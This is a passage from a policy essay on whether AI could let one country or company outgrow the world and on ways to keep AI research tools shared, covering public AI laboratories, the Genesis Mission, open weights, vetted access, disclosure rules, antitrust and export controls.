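Davidson finds imitation a more convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Foreign companies can use distillation to copy American models, and engineers can take an imported robot apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales. He thinks that would take a very large and coordinated effort, most plausibly by an alliance that builds on today's restrictions on exporting chips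 to authoritarian countries. By the same reasoning, the technology exports that the White House wants would make American dominance less likely to last.

A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that automated laboratories would leak much less, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the staff. On this view, even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good argument about research secrets, but it applies less well to products, because a country has to sell things to profit from trade, and its customers can study what they buy.

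A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar power in space would stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. Other countries would have good reason to resist such a claim while they still could.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital. If it began with $1 trillion of equipment that doubled itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, which is closer to what Davidson first expected, this would take nine years. He now thinks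 faster doubling is more plausible than he did, but still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in.

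## What could keep discoveries and research tools widely shared, and at what cost?

AI companies have chosen to publish many of their discoveries, so most proposals for wider sharing concern the AI systems and the computing power behind them. Governments could build their own systems, pay for access to private ones, or order companies to share. Governments can also restrict sharing, as China and the United States do with export controls.

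### A public laboratory for AI

Nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos proposed that governments pay for frontier AI systems for academics. His model in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) is the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Every researcher would get free basic access, and those with bigger projects would apply for teams of agents and more computing power.

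Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons. Some research data are confidential. Researchers type unpublished ideas into these systems and need to know that no later model will reuse them. Competition rewards companies for speed, while science also needs careful checking and explanation. Finally, companies keep their strongest models internal, so only researchers they employ or select can use them. He mentions Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade to a record about gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.

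Science Business reported in 2024 that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers wanted a public AI facility for academic research because they worried about private companies' dominance. The EU has since begun to develop RAISE, a shared resource for AI in science, and has invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI computing centres. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers.

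Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that none of the Commission's plans resembles CERN. Governments founded CERN by treaty and fund it entirely with public money, which protects it from industry's influence. The Commission expects the gigafactories to attract at least €20 billion on top of their public funding, and whoever provides that money will probably want a say in how the gigafactories are used. Academics may also have to compete with businesses for time on public machines. The Lisbon Council (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants an EU-wide system to divide computing power among public research, smaller companies and start-ups.

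Spreading resources widely also conflicts with building a leading model. Another think tank, CFG, argues that European AI science is too fragmented, because frontier research benefits from having computers and talent in one place. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, goes further, using "CERN for AI" to mean a single, highly secure project that would merge the existing frontier efforts. Such a project might give scientists better access than private companies do, but scientists would depend on one institution.

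### Public budgets and company spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. The table compares Fitzgerald's lower figure with public programmes and with CFG's estimate, in *Building CERN for AI*, of what a European facility would need.

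| Programme | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operations centre for the US national AI research resource | $35 million | Five years |
| US regional AI hubs | $100 million | Initial programme, ten hubs |
| Canadian AI computing | C$2 billion | Five years |
| US Genesis Mission, from federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments by November 2026 |
| EU gigafactories, public share | Up to €10 billion | Call open in 2026 |
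| CFG's proposed CERN for AI | €30–35 billion, not yet funded | First three years |
| Four American technology companies | $720–740 billion | 2026 |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, it takes them a little over two days to spend what the federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, and two to three weeks to spend what CFG's whole project would need.

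This comparison makes public research look weaker than it is, because the companies build most of their data centres to serve paying customers. The $5 billion would buy enough computing at OpenAI's public prices for about 770 efforts the size of the Navier–Stokes proof. Governments can afford a great deal of research with existing models, but it is much harder for them to keep training new ones that match the leaders. A model is usually overtaken within months, whereas a collider can remain the best in the world for decades.

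A cheaper public facility could run open-weight models on its own computers, which would protect researchers' ideas but leave them about three months behind.

### The Genesis Mission and the national research resource

The US government's Genesis Mission began in November 2025 and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy leads it, and about 15 agencies take part. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Where researchers use the companies' own models, the programme widens access but leaves the companies in control of them.

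By October, the Genesis Mission had chosen 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve of the larger ones, which share $159 million. One will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size so that AI systems can train on it. If the database is public, it could help many groups, as the Protein Data Bank helped both AlphaFold and its imitators. Another will simulate a fusion device for the company building it, so the benefits may be much narrower.

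The main objection is that the money is taken from other research. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the $5 billion comes from the budgets of existing agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even so, if the wider cuts go ahead, some laboratories could get better AI but lose the money they need to test its suggestions.

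Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission's impact.

The National AI Research Resource is a smaller scheme that connects American researchers with computing power, data and models from government, universities and companies. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the new centre that will run the scheme's website and help its users. The centre's budget is $7 million a year, about what the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at public prices. The computing power that researchers get through the scheme comes from other budgets. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up regional hubs with state and local governments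 (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

Sharing data costs much less than competing for chips. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) describes a $24.5 million platform that lets scientists search and use one another's data while each laboratory keeps its files on its own machines. The platform is meant especially for institutions with little equipment. Companies may benefit from open data too, without making it less useful to anyone else. But they have far more computing power to exploit it, so open data alone won't close the gap in capability.

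Someone also has to ration publicly funded AI resources. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) notes that universities must decide how to divide their limited supply among researchers and fields. If they favour people with a record of successful AI projects, the resources will mostly go to groups that were already ahead.

### Releasing model weights

A company that releases a model's weights shares the system itself, and others can keep using it even if the company fails or changes its mind. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) collects the main arguments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who builds open models, and Kevin Xu have argued that open models support education, innovation and competition. Lambert also wants the United States to invest in them because China leads in open models.

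The strongest argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo the release. If a company discovers that criminals are using a hosted model to attack hospitals, it can close their accounts and add safeguards. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and the company cannot stop them.

Lambert's list includes two replies. A February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that open text models had increased documented risks only very slightly. Florian Brand argued in 2026 that people regularly get around the safeguards on closed models, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse either.

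The first reply is out of date because the best open models can now do much more, including hacking. Brand's point is still a good one, but imperfect safeguards can slow attackers down. If a closed model finds a new kind of software flaw, defenders may have several months to repair their systems before an open model can find it too. The case for release is therefore stronger when a model adds little to what attackers can already do.

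Release also reduces what a developer can earn. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and then publishes the weights. Other companies can sell access to the model for less than the developer because they don't have to recover that $1 billion. This is the problem Arrow described, and if every developer had to publish its weights, fewer would pay for training. Some developers can make money in other ways. Amazon, for example, released Ergo and also rents out computers on which customers can run it.

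A government could compensate developers by buying a model's weights and publishing them, much as Williams suggested for Celera's genes. Waiting a year would probably make the purchase cheaper, because the price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. But open models are only about three months behind closed ones, so scientists would gain little from a year-old closed model. The government would have to buy a recent model to make much difference, while it is most expensive and its risks are least understood.

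Even with open weights, researchers lack training data, which is becoming harder to get. Lambert cites *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that documented a rapid decline in the data openly available for training AI. Companies that can pay for data or collect it from their customers will be hurt less than universities.

### Access for vetted researchers

A company can instead give only approved researchers access to a powerful model, or to a version with fewer safeguards. Biological resource centres control access to cell cultures in a similar way, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3's weights. CFG suggests tiers of membership for its proposed CERN for AI so that more members could join later without exposing sensitive technology.

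Vetting lets in some dangerous applicants and rejects some honest ones. Suppose 100,000 researchers apply for access and 20 of them intend harm. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones would let in two dangerous people and turn away about 5,000 honest researchers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage someone could do with the model. It may be worthwhile for a model that could help someone make a virus, but not for one that mostly proves theorems.

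The rejected researchers would probably include many from little-known universities and from countries the company distrusts. Koukoulopoulos's worry about a two-tier system applies here too, because a company that chooses its users can favour friendly ones. An independent committee could decide who gets access, as committees do for time on large telescopes. It could also require researchers to publish their findings, so that vetted access would spread results as well as the use of a system.

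Vetted access works less well against competitors. A rival might employ an approved academic, or train its own model on the answers that academic gets from the system. The AlphaFold 3 terms forbid such training, but the company would struggle to detect a breach.

### Telling the public about internal models

Outsiders cannot judge how far behind they are if they do not know what internal models can do. A disclosure rule could require each company to report when an internal model passes certain tests, how much computing power it used and which scientific problems the company has tried to solve with it. The company would not have to share the model itself.

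Existing requests and rules cover only part of this. The advisory group's requests concern only AI mathematics. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal models. Those summaries may help officials prevent disasters, but a chemist could not use them to find out whether a company has a model that could do her research in an afternoon.

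Disclosure can also encourage a race, as the rumour about the Millennium problems did. If a public report showed that one company's model had suddenly become much better at designing drugs, every rival would know where to invest. They would catch up sooner, which is good for competition, but they might take less care over safety.

Companies could instead report to a regulator immediately and to the public after three or six months. Historians and economists would still get reliable data on the gap between internal and released models. The delay would make the data less useful to a doctoral student deciding which problem to work on. But companies could, with little risk, immediately publish a list of problems they had tried and failed to solve.

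### Paying people to understand the results

When a published proof is too hard to read, more people are needed to study it, and funding them could spread both the result and the method. OpenAI's October release might require 31 years of such work. At $200,000 a year for salary and other costs, that would cost $6.2 million, about as much as the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone. OpenAI has promised some of the funding that the advisory group asked for.

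Mathematicians also need a reason to do this work. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how the profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit in hiring and promotion for turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics. It also recommends that they value independent proofs and partial progress even where AI has produced overlapping results, which would help someone in Stadlmann's position.

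The summit called for connected, curated repositories of mathematics that could hold databases, explanations and interactive work as well as papers. Experts would also maintain libraries of formal proofs, in languages such as Lean, for others to reuse. A mathematician could then look up a theorem, see whether a computer had checked it and find the clearest explanation, instead of searching through hundreds of files on a company's website.

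These changes would take up scarce time, and the summit's report acknowledges that they may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. They would also weaken the priority system, since the report recommends that mathematicians stop placing the most value on being first, particularly where AI can produce the argument with little effort. That might make people less afraid to discuss unfinished work, but the race for priority also makes scientists publish quickly. A committee will also find it harder to agree on who explained a theorem best than on who proved it first.

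A longer-term problem is whether enough people will learn mathematics. Gireeja Ranade, a professor at Berkeley, argues in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026) that even a society that needed only the greatest mathematicians would have to train tens of thousands of students to find them. She says that many undergraduates in her laboratory used to apply for PhDs, but many now prefer to go straight into industry. Everyone benefits from having people who can understand and question what AI produces, but each student has to give up years to learn how. Students may therefore need scholarships and secure jobs, even if, as Ranade expects, AI becomes good at explaining its own proofs.

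### Compulsory licences and competition law

A competition authority could in principle force a dominant AI company to share, as an antitrust case forced Bell to. Historical cases suggest that follow-on invention might then rise by about a fifth, and that new and small companies would benefit most.

Such an order would probably achieve less in AI. Bell only had to let others use inventions it had already disclosed. An AI company's most valuable assets are secret, so it would have to hand over its weights, data and training methods. Even then, rivals might need its engineers to explain them, as British scientists found with the atomic bomb.

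The other problem is that a lawsuit can take too long. The government sued Bell in 1949 and settled seven years later. If the length of task that leading AI models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, it would double about 15 times during a case of that length. A licence for the model that was leading when the case began would be almost worthless by the end.

An order about future behaviour would stay useful for longer. An authority could require a company to sell access to all researchers on the same terms, including those who work for its rivals, or to release a model to outsiders within a fixed time of using it for its own research. It could also cancel contract terms that stop customers from training their own models on its models' answers. These measures would widen access to AI systems, but they could discourage investment more than the Bell order did. Bell had already made the inventions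 it had to license, while an AI company could respond by spending less on its next model or by not using it for science.

### Export controls

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, of AI agents that serve defence or important government work, and of some designs for advanced AI chips. Other technologies could be exported with a licence.

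China's draft AI export rules cover putting a restricted model on computers abroad but not foreigners' access to it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Published results could therefore continue to spread freely.

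The effect on future open-weight models is less clear. If a new Chinese model used an unpublished, restricted technology, its developer might need a licence before releasing the weights. Chinese companies make most of the popular open models, so even a short delay would affect laboratories elsewhere, and a refusal would affect them much more. Researchers who then had to use the model over the internet would be sending their ideas to a company in China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, and experts quoted by the state-run Global Times say it will not impede scientific exchange. How officials use the licences will be better evidence of its effect than either statement.

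The United States has instead restricted an input. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. The usual reason is security, because armies and laboratories can use the same chips. The controls have not stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from getting within about three months of the best released American model. They probably do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese researchers can run and how many experiments they can try.

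Chip controls don't restrict scientific papers, unlike the wartime blockade and boycott that cut scientists off from German journals after 1914. But a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips may make fewer discoveries for scientists everywhere to read about. The controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips and keep its technology from leaving the country. If China restricts the release of open-weight models, American universities could lose some of the best models they can run themselves.

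Withholding the cryptography findings restricted results more directly than controls on chips and weights do, and it did not require an export law. When governments control only chips and weights, scientists can still learn from one another's published work. If governments also began to treat ordinary discoveries in biology or materials as security secrets, a shared laboratory or an open-weight model could help others rediscover the results, but the secrecy would still have delayed them.
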